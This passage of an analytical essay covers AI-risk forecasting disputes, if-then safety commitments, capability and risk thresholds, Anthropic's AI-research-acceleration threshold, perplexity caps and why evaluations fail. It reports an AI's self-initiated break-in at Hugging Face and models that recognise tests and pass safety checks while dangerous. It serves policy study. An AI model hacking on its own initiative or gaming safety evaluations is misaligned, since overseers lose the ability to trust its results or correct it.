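| Risk if they find them | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Risk if they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

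The compromise chance of a finding is 22%, so the average gap afterward is

0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2 ≈ 21.7 points

That is about one percentage point less than the current gap. (The narrowing is 1.2 points in the study's summary, but these forecasts imply 1.0.) The question removes 5.35% of the total disagreement, by the Institute's measure.

Almost all of the narrowing comes from Yael. With her own 31.5% chance of the finding, her average estimate afterward would still be 22.9%. With the compromise chance of 22%, it would be 21.9%. Blake's estimate hardly changes either way. The question brings them together mainly because Yael would become less worried if evaluators found nothing. A finding would push them further apart, so a dramatic demonstration is likely to divide the two sides at first.

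Some participants disagreed about whether a finding that AI had dangerous abilities should make them more or less worried. Several in the worried group thought such a finding would be reassuring, because it would mean evaluators had caught the danger in time. One skeptic thought AI might have the abilities only in a very weak form.

This problem was worse for economic growth. The median worried participant gave a 43% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070, while the median skeptic gave 2%. Every skeptic's estimate was below the lowest in the worried group. The two sides' predictions differed widely, as a good test requires, but participants disagreed about what such growth would mean. Ten thought it would make catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make it less likely, and four thought it would make no difference. Some saw it as proof that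 people could control powerful AI, and others saw it as proof that dangerous AI was close. Learning the answer would, in expectation, leave the median pair further apart.

The question about alignment researchers was the worried group's most informative question for 2030, but the median skeptic found it uninformative. The skeptics' best question was whether superforecasters would change their minds. These preferences need not reflect group loyalty, since a change of mind among careful people suggests that they have seen new evidence. But each side doubts the other's judgment, so neither group's experts can serve as a shared test.

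The tests most likely to bring the two sides closer to agreement are therefore those where they expect different results, would draw similar conclusions from each result, and trust whoever judges the result. The METR question partly meets all three conditions. The question about economic growth fails the second, and the one involving alignment researchers fails the third.

Tests that suit both sides may also be less relevant to the dispute. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, a paper from an adversarial collaboration on theories of consciousness, warns that researchers who look for experiments on which every theory makes a prediction can end up testing peripheral claims. The Institute required answers by 2030, which may have excluded the events that matter most to a disagreement about 2100.

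The rankings are also uncertain, because each group had only 11 people and their conditional forecasts were unstable. One question asked about two AI disasters by 2030, with the second killing at least 100,000 people or causing $10 billion in damage. After ten minutes' thought, the worried group's median risk of existential catastrophe if this happened was 37%. After about an hour, it was 17%, lower than its estimate if the disasters did not happen. Individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%.

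### What they still disagreed about

By the end, each side could summarize most of the other's arguments, so simple misunderstanding does not explain their disagreement. But a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement noticed that the skeptics' summary left out the worried group's claim that survival requires many things to go right. That claim came first in the worried group's list of its own best arguments, and Soares made the same point against Carlsmith's chain of steps. The skeptics' own list began with the reverse argument, that extinction requires many things to go wrong.

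The groups also started from different reference classes. Skeptics relied on the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group relied on what happened to other large animals when humans arrived. As with Laplace's rule, the estimate depends mostly on the comparison chosen, and two months of discussion gave neither side much new evidence about which to use.

Another reader argued that a complicated argument is probably bad if it doesn't persuade smart people with good forecasting records. That would be a strong reason to side with the skeptics, but no one has shown that skill at short-range forecasting carries over to questions like this one.

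The two sides were much closer about the long run. The Institute asked both groups how likely AI was to cause extinction, halve the population or make most people's lives very bad within 1,000 years. The worried group's median was 40% and the skeptics' was 30%, but the groups expected the harm at different times.

| Period in which AI causes a very bad outcome | Worried group | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
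| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |

Both groups expected AI to outperform people at most mental work by 2100, but they disagreed about how long AI would then take to replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The worried group's median date was 2045, and the skeptics' was 2450. The skeptics expected delays because robots would lag behind software, some important tasks would still need people, and societies might decide not to deploy the most powerful systems.

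This helps explain why progress on AI benchmarks was a poor crux. Skeptics already expected AI to become very capable, so more capable AI does not contradict their view. Evidence about the delays would be more relevant, such as how quickly companies hand important decisions to AI once it can make them, or how quickly robots improve.

The study appeared in the journal *Risk Analysis* as Rosenberg and Karger (2025), *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*. Its results leave open whether a better crux exists, and the Institute has invited readers to find one. The Institute also points out that if a single question could remove most of a large disagreement, the two sides would probably disagree less already.

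### Asking questions in sequence

The participants gave forecasts that assumed one event at a time, so the Institute doesn't know what they would believe if several happened together. A second alarming event might barely raise their estimates of the risk if it has the same cause as the first, or raise them a lot if it rules out a harmless explanation of the first.

Conditional trees are one way to deal with this. The Forecasting Research Institute says its project uses AI experts' forecasts to build the most informative tree of conditional probabilities about AI risk. The researchers start with the main question and look for an earlier event that would change the answer a lot. They then look for the most informative next question if that event happens, and for the most informative one if it doesn't, which may be different.

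Suppose someone puts the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 10%. They see a 25% chance that evaluators will find by 2030 that AI can avoid being shut down. This finding would raise their estimate of the risk to 22%. Otherwise, they would lower it to 6%. If evaluators do find this, the most useful next question may be whether governments agree to stop building larger systems, which the person thinks is 30% likely. If evaluators don't, it may be whether AI takes over most AI research anyway, which the person thinks is 40% likely.

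| Path | Chance of this path | Risk at the end of it |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find the ability, and governments agree to stop | 7.5% | 8% |
| Evaluators find the ability, and governments don't agree | 17.5% | 28% |
| Evaluators don't find it, but AI takes over AI research | 30% | 12% |
| Evaluators don't find it, and people still do the research | 45% | 2% |

Multiplying each risk by the chance of its path and adding the results gives the original 10%. Carlsmith's six steps followed a single route to catastrophe, while a tree also records what happens when a step fails. An opponent can fill in the same tree, and the two can then compare how likely they think each path is separately from how much risk they see at the end of it. If both put the risk at 28% when governments do nothing, but disagree about whether governments will act, they can use what governments do as a shared test.

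The Institute's 2023 study drew some of its possible cruxes from the experts in the trees project. But trees quickly become too large to fill in, because ten yes-or-no questions in a row produce 1,024 paths. Only one path will happen, so nobody can grade the forecasts for the others. Even forecasts for the path that happens may not predict how people will react to it.

### A test that AI had already passed

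An agreed test is more useful if people can run it soon. In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters about human-caused epidemics. The median expert estimated a 0.3% chance of one killing more than 100,000 people in 2028.

The researchers then described 13 things that AI might be able to do and asked how each would change that estimate. One was matching the best of several teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which poses problems that arise in laboratory experiments. The experts' median estimate rose to 1.5% when they assumed AI would do this by early 2026. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, the generalists gave similar answers.

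Here, two groups that often disagree about AI agreed on the direction and rough size of the update. The question was also narrow and had an objective answer. Most participants thought AI wouldn't reach this level until after 2030. The Institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, then compared OpenAI's o3 model with teams of virologists and found that o3 had already reached this level by April 2025.

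If their answers are taken at face value, the experts should put the annual risk at about 1.5% now that AI has passed the test. But that figure was only a prediction of what they would believe if AI passed. An expert might reasonably reply that if AI could pass so early, the test must be easier than it seemed. They might also say this just to avoid changing their mind. To tell which, researchers would have to ask the same experts again and see whether those who give this reply can name a harder test they would accept.

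Experts in the study also estimated how much safeguards would reduce the risk. In a scenario where AI enabled half of non-experts to make live influenza virus, the median expert put the annual risk of an epidemic that kills at least 100,000 people at 1.25%. That estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies kept their most capable models closed and protected them against misuse, and the law required companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders. We can use these estimates to calculate how much is worth spending on the safeguards. In this scenario, reducing the risk by 0.85 percentage points would save at least 850 lives a year on average. At $5 million per life, that would justify spending about $4 billion a year.

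The participants had said what they would believe if the test was passed, but no government or company had promised to introduce these safeguards in response. OpenAI raised its rating of its models' biological and other weapons risks to "high" in 2025, but it did so under its own thresholds, which link test results to precautions.

### Did the attack on Hugging Face change anyone's estimate?

The skeptics in the 2023 study said that real demonstrations of dangerous behavior would persuade them more than theory would, so the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's AI was the kind of event that should have changed their views.

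For one of the study's questions, participants forecast whether a developer would try to disable or destroy an AI that had cost at least $10 million after it showed power-seeking behavior, such as hacking on its own initiative. The break-in resembles that example, but a "yes" also requires the developer to try to disable or destroy the system.

If the answer was yes, the worried group's median estimate of the risk was 30%, up from 25% at the start of the study, and the skeptics' was 0.2%, up from 0.1%. So even if the attack had met every condition, we would expect the skeptics' median estimate to double but the gap between the groups to widen by about five percentage points.

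To measure how the attack changed experts' estimates, researchers need answers from the same people to the same question before and after July 2026. The 2022 tournament, the AI Impacts survey and the MIT panel all ended before the attack. Comparing one of them with a new survey would mix changes of mind with differences in who answered and what counted as a catastrophe. Hubinger gave estimates before and after, but for different outcomes and periods. The row in September showed that AI researchers were willing to defend high numbers in public, but not that the attack had raised those numbers. A panel that questions the same experts repeatedly, as the Institute designed LEAP to do, is better suited to detecting a change.

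Even then, it would be hard to separate the attack's effect on forecasts from that of other news. The worried group's median fell by five points in two months in 2023, as much as their forecasts imply it would rise after the attack. Researchers could reduce this problem by asking people for their estimates within days of an event and having them explain any change.

They should also compare the change with people's predictions. In the 2023 study, worried participants mostly said that new AI policies would make little difference to their estimates. Yet several lowered their estimates that spring because politicians and the public were taking AI more seriously, before most such policies existed. If people misjudge their own reactions this badly, an agreed test could produce a clear result and still not change their estimates as both sides had promised.

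### A promise to reconsider in 2028

People can also commit in advance to reconsidering their views without an opponent. *Consider chilling out in 2028*, posted in about June 2025, asked people worried about AI to stop and seriously reconsider their focus on doom in January 2028 if the situation still felt "basically like it does today". It suggested that they might be expressing personal distress through their fears about AI, and that in that case the danger would always seem to be increasing without arriving. The post was meant as something readers could point to when the date came.

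A fixed date makes it harder to keep postponing the question. But the writer admitted to not knowing how to define "basically like it does today", and the test is harder to agree on because the post also suggests reconsidering if there has been more evidence of "increasing direness" than of actual doom. A worried person would treat increasingly dangerous AI as a reason for more concern, while the writer would treat it as a sign that the warnings never end. Like the participants who disagreed about economic growth, they could draw opposite conclusions from the same events.

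The first person to reply raised a more basic objection, that few people expect anything terrible by 2028. They said that most people with fairly short timelines consider around 2032 to 2037 the most likely period. Suppose someone gives a 20% chance of catastrophe by 2100, including a 1% chance before January 2028. If no catastrophe has happened by then, their estimate should fall only to 19/99, or 19.2%.

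The writer had also foreseen a dispute about *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI advances extremely fast. If its predictions failed, supporters could say that the warning had worked. The writer therefore asked readers to work out beforehand what they would expect to see if the predictions had been wrong from the start, and what they would expect if publishing them had changed the outcome. For instance, if the warning had worked, there should be records of companies or governments slowing down because of it. If AI had hit technical limits, companies would have kept spending and trying to go faster but made less progress.

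## Can agreed tests decide when to act?

In an if-then commitment, a company or government promises in advance to introduce a particular safeguard if an agreed test produces a particular result. Holden Karnofsky, who helped METR develop the idea in 2023, explained it in a primer for the Carnegie Endowment (2024). In the form he describes, a developer commits to having safeguards Y in place if an AI model has capability X, and to delaying the model if they aren't ready.

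Karnofsky's main example of a tripwire is a model's ability to guide a malicious novice through making and releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, with a substantial chance of success. A company whose model has this ability may offer the model only in ways that reliably stop determined users from getting such help, and must store it where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it. If the company can't do both, it should neither deploy the model nor keep a copy.

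People can accept this commitment while disagreeing about how soon AI will reach the tripwire. Someone who expects AI to reach it next year also expects the safeguards then, while someone who thinks that will never happen expects to pay for little more than the testing.

Forecasts from the 2023 adversarial collaboration suggest that agreed tests could decide when to act, even on a costly measure. Suppose a measure costs $1 trillion and removes one-hundredth of the risk of an existential catastrophe, counted as eight billion deaths. At $5 million per life, it breaks even when the risk is 0.25%. The skeptics' median estimate of the risk was 0.12%, but it was 1% if evaluators found that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. A skeptic with those estimates should reject the measure now but could promise to support it after such a finding. The worried group would want the measure immediately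 but would presumably prefer the promise to nothing.

If the measure cost $10 trillion, the break-even point would be 2.5%, and the same skeptic would still reject it after the finding. With an if-then commitment, people can avoid arguing about how likely the trigger is, but they must still agree that the safeguard will be worth its cost if the trigger occurs.

### From company policies to EU rules

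Anthropic and OpenAI published the first company policies of this kind in late 2023, and Google DeepMind followed in 2024. OpenAI's first version rated models as low, medium, high or critical in four areas of risk. The company would deploy a model only if it rated medium or below with safeguards in place, and would stop developing any model that still rated critical. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to set thresholds above which they would consider a risk intolerable. That December, *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) proposed six capabilities that might deserve such commitments.

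Karnofsky did not expect voluntary promises to keep the risks low, because companies would be tempted to break them when they saw a large commercial opportunity. He also accepted that early commitments might need an escape clause letting a company stop complying if a competitor without such a policy was close to building a more capable model. The least careful competitor could then release everyone else from their promises. He hoped regulators would turn the policies into rules once companies had learned what was practical.

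The European Union has taken a step in that direction. Since August 2025, its AI Act has required developers of the largest general-purpose models, roughly those trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, to evaluate them and reduce any large-scale risks. The European Commission published a code of practice in July 2025 that gives developers one way to comply. Companies that sign it agree to define measurable risk tiers based on what a model can do, and to explain which safeguards they will use at each tier. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign.

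### What a capability threshold leaves out

Nearly all these policies use capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a developer has to add safeguards. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) contrasts them with risk thresholds, which set the highest acceptable probability of a given amount of harm. Other industries often use risk thresholds. US aviation rules allow at most a one in a billion chance per flight-hour of a failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing. British nuclear regulators consider a risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant per year and broadly acceptable below one in a million.

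Anyone who sets a capability threshold still has to make a judgment about such numbers, even though the threshold appears to avoid them. In a footnote to his primer, Karnofsky suggests that a "substantial chance" of making a weapon might mean more than 10%. Under that definition, a model that gave novices a 9% chance would need no extra safeguards. If one novice tried each year and a successful attack killed 100,000 people, the model would cause up to 9,000 deaths a year on average. With one attempt per century, the average would be up to 90 a year. Two people could agree on the threshold while accepting risks that differ by a factor of 100, because it doesn't specify how many people will try.

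The 10% figure is also far looser than other industries' limits. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, the limits that Koessler and colleagues cite range from one in a million to one in 100 billion per year. A model just below the tripwire would meet the loosest of these limits only if novices attempted an attack no more than about once in 100,000 years. Terrorists have already tried to make such weapons, so attempts are much more common than that.

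The comparison makes the tripwire look somewhat worse than it is, since AI may bring larger benefits than a chemical plant and some novices might succeed without AI. Where the danger already exists, Koessler and colleagues recommend counting only the increase in risk that a model causes. But if each company compares its model with its competitors' models, each can use the others' recklessness to excuse its own.

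The risks allowed under separate thresholds also add up. A company with one threshold for weapons, one for cyberattacks and one for loss of control accepts the combined risk from models just below all three. US regulators of rocket launches used to allow a risk of 30 in a million from each of three dangers (debris, toxic gas and blast), but replaced these limits with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together. A combined limit is harder to set for model capabilities because they have no common unit.

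Koessler and colleagues still don't want companies to base decisions mainly on risk thresholds, because nobody can estimate the risks from AI reliably. A strict limit would also reward companies for producing low estimates, and organizations can produce very low ones, as NASA's management did before the Challenger accident. They recommend using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and then relying mostly on the capability thresholds.

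Suppose a government will accept at most a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of an attack that kills 100,000 people, and intelligence agencies expect one attempt every ten years. The tripwire should be a 1% chance that an attempt succeeds, rather than 10%. Estimating the number of attempts still takes judgment, but it is a much narrower question than p(doom), and terrorism experts can dispute the estimate.

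### Anthropic's threshold for faster research

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. If AI systems build better AI systems, people may have too little time to notice and correct problems. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company wrote in a public report in August 2026 that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. Anthropic was less certain in a private version of the report, where its central estimate was a speedup of just under two times and it thought it plausible that the true figure was higher.

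METR read the private version and calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's main indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the company's July models posed little catastrophic risk, but thought they might already have crossed the early-warning threshold.

METR also studied the acceleration, using internal data from Anthropic. Most of the team concluded that by October the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or three times. Their main analysis of benchmark scores gave 1.9 times. Other assumptions about task difficulty gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

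Anthropic said in an amended securities filing on November 10 that it had met its threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. The policy allows either basis. Ajeya Cotra of METR had already written in a post that, based on METR's assessment, Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) quotes her post.

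Plausible measurements run from 1.3 to 3, so they can't establish whether the threshold of 2 has been met. The result also depends on how much of the speedup is attributed to AI. METR's team guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the increase in speed. On that estimate, AI alone would have made progress 1.8 times as fast if the overall pace doubled, which is below the threshold, and 2.6 times as fast if it tripled. People therefore needed judgment to decide whether the test had been met, even though the commitment was supposed to replace judgment with a test. Their disagreement was still far smaller than the one over p(doom), where estimates differ by a factor of hundreds.

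Acting on expected progress makes sense because safeguards take time to build. If an AI's ability at some dangerous task doubles every four months and the safeguards take a year, the company has to start building them when the ability is at one-eighth of the dangerous level. If progress is twice as fast, it has to start at one sixty-fourth, where the danger may be hard to see. The disadvantage is that this approach relies on a forecast. Anthropic's forecast led it to declare that it had met the threshold, but another company could just as easily use a forecast to explain why it hadn't.

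### A limit based on perplexity

In November, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman suggested a different approach, in which companies would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability and raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. They pointed to perplexity as a measure, which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had recommended a week earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). Pachocki published the company's own measurements and argued that developers should use perplexity to compare models and set shared safety standards.

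Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next piece of a text from what came before. Researchers grade it with the same logarithmic penalty that can grade a weather forecaster, and call the average penalty the loss. Perplexity is

perplexity = e^loss

Suppose a model gives the correct next piece a probability of 50% in one place and 12.5% in another. Its penalties are 0.69 and 2.08. The loss is their average, 1.39, which corresponds to a perplexity of 4. This means that, on average, the model is as uncertain as someone choosing among four equally likely options. Lower loss and perplexity mean better predictions.

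Pachocki proposed that companies adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. Each company would promise not to cross a limit until it had reached a particular milestone in its ability to understand and monitor AI. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that Cotra welcomed the idea and called perplexity a natural metric for many such schemes.

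Anthropic's chief science officer replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve too and praised loss as a research tool, but saw three drawbacks in using it to set a limit. Loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. According to a summary in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), the other two drawbacks are that developers can shift the number by changing how they train or test a model, and that a cap would push them toward more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous.

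The table gives some of the figures in oaoage's summary. The last column is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A rule against going below a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable of the two. The same problem appears in Anthropic's models, where three versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

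A cap on perplexity could still slow progress. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated that the capability scores of models anyone can download rose 52% as fast at a given perplexity as the scores of the best such models overall. If the leading companies' models follow the same pattern, a cap could at most halve the speed of progress. The slowdown could be smaller, because Ivanov isn't sure that they do, and companies under a cap would probably put more effort into methods it didn't restrict.

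A limit on perplexity is also less directly related to harm than a capability threshold. Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's graph. A company that chose a limit would therefore not know which abilities it was accepting or how likely someone was to misuse them. Koessler and colleagues see a similar weakness in limits on the computing power used for training, and would use those only to pick out models for closer testing. Perplexity might be useful for that too. Kaplan prefers to combine several measures, including a model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

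### How tests fail

METR's trial of AI's effect on developers is the clearest example of a test that progress overtook. In early 2025, METR found that experienced developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI. It began a second trial in August with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The developers chose tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI.

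Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of those in the trial said they were holding back certain tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One participant finished none of the tasks for which AI wasn't allowed. Others ran several AI agents at once and couldn't say how long each task had taken. METR (2026) concluded that its results were unreliable. Developers from the first trial took 18% less time with AI and new ones took 4% less, but both results were also consistent with a slowdown of up to 9%.

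Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI would cut six of them to nine hours and the other four to two hours, saving 38% overall. If the developer withholds those four, the trial measures a saving of only 10%. The better AI gets, the more tasks people will withhold, so the trial is most misleading when the speed-up is largest. This is a serious problem for using such a trial to check a threshold like Anthropic's. AI may not explain every refusal, though, since METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. METR is now considering shorter experiments with higher pay, and tasks that it would choose itself.

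Benchmarks fail more predictably, as models' scores approach the maximum. GPT-3 scored 43.9% on the MMLU knowledge test in 2020, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93%, and companies have stopped reporting the results, according to Understanding AI.

Tests for dangerous abilities similarly become less informative as models improve. Most are much easier than the dangerous task, because evaluators can't ask volunteers to build a real weapon. Karnofsky explains that a model that fails an easy test is probably not dangerous, but one that passes may or may not be. Once models pass every easy test, evaluators lose their main way of ruling out danger. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on what the model could do.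 METR relied partly on past trends and information from Anthropic to judge that the model probably couldn't fully automate research projects lasting several weeks.

Companies publish scores on tests of whether their models behave as intended, but it is hard to tell whether a good score means that training made a model safer or only taught it what the tests reward. Models may also recognize that they are being tested. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation of its safety case that this may be more common than the company believes.

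Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model would try to escape human control, and safe models pass a test for such behavior 95% of the time. If a dangerous model would pass only 10% of the time, a pass lowers the probability that the model is dangerous to about 1%. If a dangerous model can usually recognize the test and would pass 80% of the time, the company can truthfully report the same result, but it lowers the probability only to about 9%.

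Some dangers may give no usable warning. Anthropic's report also mentions that models' abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as developers make them larger, so one model could be far below a threshold and the next far above it. Karnofsky recommends leaving a buffer by acting when tests suggest that a tripwire is near, but nobody knows how wide the buffer must be to allow for a sudden jump. He also thinks that if-then commitments are poorly suited to harms that build up through many small incidents, because no single result marks the point at which to act. It is also impossible to set a tripwire for a danger that nobody has thought of.

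AI companies mostly set and grade their own tests. Anthropic changed its threshold for automated AI research between its previous risk report and its August report. Companies sometimes have good reasons to change a threshold, such as a better understanding of the danger, but outsiders can't rely on a threshold that a company may change as its models approach it.

Outside evaluators help, within limits the companies set. When METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, it relied mainly on information from Anthropic, which could review and edit METR's summary. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions. In November, METR's evaluators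 disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence they found most informative, so readers had to take more on trust.

### Producing the evidence first

By September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had both reported slowing some training to improve safety after a series of incidents in which their models misbehaved. People had begun discussing how outsiders could verify companies' promises to slow down further. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argued that this discussion was premature because companies' safety claims were too vague for anyone to verify or disprove. Researchers had no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI would try to undermine human control, and no company's public claims covered all the important questions about that risk.

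Cotra thinks reducing the risk durably will probably require technical standards that apply to the whole industry, including in other countries. But people can't write good standards without knowing how large the danger is now, what each company does about it and how well those measures work. Cotra therefore wants companies and outside investigators to produce much more evidence, and to publish as much of it as possible along with their conclusions. In the meantime, companies should still slow down when safety requires it.

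Publishing the evidence would let companies copy safety methods that work, which they can't easily do in private because they are competitors. Scientists outside the industry could also take part. They would suffer from a catastrophe like everyone else but have less to gain from fast progress, so they would probably favor more cautious standards. Readers could judge the evaluators, and companies would find it harder to hire a friendly one. Cotra works for METR, which carries out investigations of this kind and could benefit from demand for them, but publication would expose METR's work to the same scrutiny.

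METR came fairly close to Cotra's standard when it investigated the Hugging Face break-in, publishing its methods but not its prompts or code. Its assessment of Anthropic, six weeks after the essay, fell much further short. According to Brinsa, METR conceded that readers of that assessment had to rely on its judgment more than was ideal. Anthropic said the details were missing because they could help other developers go faster. If so, publishing them might increase the danger that METR was trying to measure.

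Companies can avoid some of this conflict by publishing measurements without the methods behind them. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes public figures for how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents and how companies divide their computing power. Anthropic also plans to give evaluators from several outside organizations roughly the same access as its own risk assessors. Publishing measurements alone can still help competitors. Pachocki wrote that OpenAI's perplexity figures gave them a clearer picture of the company's position, but considered shared safety measures urgent enough to justify publishing the figures.

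## What do scenarios offer in place of probabilities?

Scenario planners describe several ways the future could go and ask how a plan would do in each, to look for dangers that nobody has thought of. They usually don't estimate how likely each future is. A company can't set a threshold for a danger until someone identifies it, and knowing someone's p(doom) doesn't help identify it.

### How planners build scenarios

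Harford's story about the mainframe computer company comes from Kees van der Heijden, who once ran scenario planning at the oil company Shell. The computer company's planners had forecast demand for computing power without asking what kind of machine would supply it.

The planners could have started with the uncertainties that mattered most to the business, such as whether small computers would become cheap and whether customers would want their own machines or go on sharing a large one. Two answers to each question give four combinations. One makes little sense, because in it everyone buys a small computer even though small computers stay expensive. The planners could have dropped that one and written a short account of each of the other three.

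Then they would have tested their plans against all three futures. Another mainframe factory would pay off as long as customers kept sharing machines, but it could ruin the company if cheap computers ended up on every desk. A smaller factory and a new line of small computers would earn less in the two futures that favored mainframes, but the company would survive in all three. Finally, the planners would have picked signposts, observable events that show early which future is arriving. One good signpost would have been the share of new business software written for small computers.

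The UK government has used a larger version of this method for AI. According to the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), officials and more than 70 experts began in 2023 with five uncertainties, including how capable AI would become, how safe it would be and how far countries would cooperate. They gave each uncertainty two extreme outcomes for 2030, which made 32 possible combinations. Removing the incoherent or implausible ones left 13, and the experts voted for the five they found most varied and informative.

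The 2026 update also has five scenarios. In "Slow Burn", progress slows and AI causes less disruption than people expected. In "Take-Off", AI outperforms experts at virtually all mental work, companies neglect safety as they race one another, and misaligned systems pose severe risks. The scenarios leave out anything the UK government might do, so that officials can test policies against them. Suppose a department plans to retrain office workers who lose their jobs to AI. That could work in "Augmented Growth", where many new jobs appear, but not in "Transformation Economy", where people have no part in most tasks. The department would then know it also needed a plan to support people who can't find work.

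Scenario planners have to discard most possible combinations of factors, and low likelihood is not their only reason. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) presents five scenarios from the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank. The team cut 25 factors to nine and treated each as a yes-or-no question, which gives 512 combinations. In its account of the method, the think tank says it left out futures in which powerful open models spread without large-scale misuse, "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse matters more to policymakers. That is sensible for planning, but it means that nobody can conclude that a bad future has a 60% chance because three out of five scenarios end badly.

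Signposts can show when a scenario is out of date. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) presents four scenarios written for the OECD, using information available up to October 2025.

| OECD scenario | What AI can do in 2030 |
|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Tasks that take people hours, with unreliable results and much human help |
| Progress slows | Clearly defined tasks that take people hours or days |
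| Progress continues | Many professional computer tasks that take people a month |
| Progress accelerates | Matches or surpasses people at mental work, and can revise its own broad goals |

Hobbs and colleagues assigned no probabilities and found too little evidence to rule out any of the four scenarios. A year later, there was enough evidence to rule out a stall at the 2025 level. AI had solved a major open mathematics problem, and its score on FrontierMath had risen from about 41% to 94%. Progress could still stop, but at a higher level than the OECD's first scenario describes. These signposts show how fast AI is improving, so a government can't use them to judge whether rapid progress will be safe or dangerous.

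### Choosing a plan without choosing a probability

Robust decision making is a way to find a plan that does acceptably well in most futures, since often no plan is best in all of them. Lempert, Nakicenovic and colleagues (2004), in *Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers*, recommend it for "deep uncertainty", where people don't know or can't agree on how a system works, how likely its inputs are, or how to value the results. Analysts using it start with the available policies and look for the futures in which each would fail. The usual approach is to estimate probabilities first and then choose the policy with the best expected result.

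A computer generates thousands of futures by varying the assumptions in a model. Analysts separate the futures where a policy does well from those where it does badly, and work out what the bad ones have in common. They then look for a cheap change that would make the policy do better in those futures, and test the revised policy.

Regret is a common measure of how badly a plan does. It is the plan's cost in a given future minus the cost of the best plan for that future. Suppose a coastal city is deciding how high to build a sea wall. The table gives the total cost of construction and flood damage in millions of dollars, with the regret in brackets.

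| Plan | Small rise in sea level | Medium rise | Large rise | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low wall | 100 (0) | 500 (50) | 1,500 (900) | 900 |
| High wall | 600 (500) | 600 (150) | 600 (0) | 500 |
| Low wall on strong foundations, raised later if necessary | 200 (100) | 450 (0) | 700 (100) | 100 |

The wall that the city can raise later is the best plan in only one future, but in every future it costs at most $100 million more than the best plan. Someone who chose the best plan for the most likely future might have picked a different one.

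Probabilities are still used at the end, but they can be less precise. If we ignore the medium rise for simplicity, the low wall has a lower expected cost than the adjustable wall only if the chance of a large rise is below 11%, and the high wall does only if it is above 80%. An engineer who puts the chance at 15% and another who puts it at 75% can therefore agree on the adjustable wall. Lempert and colleagues similarly show how likely severe climate damage and large swings in the climate would have to be before another strategy became better than the one they present.

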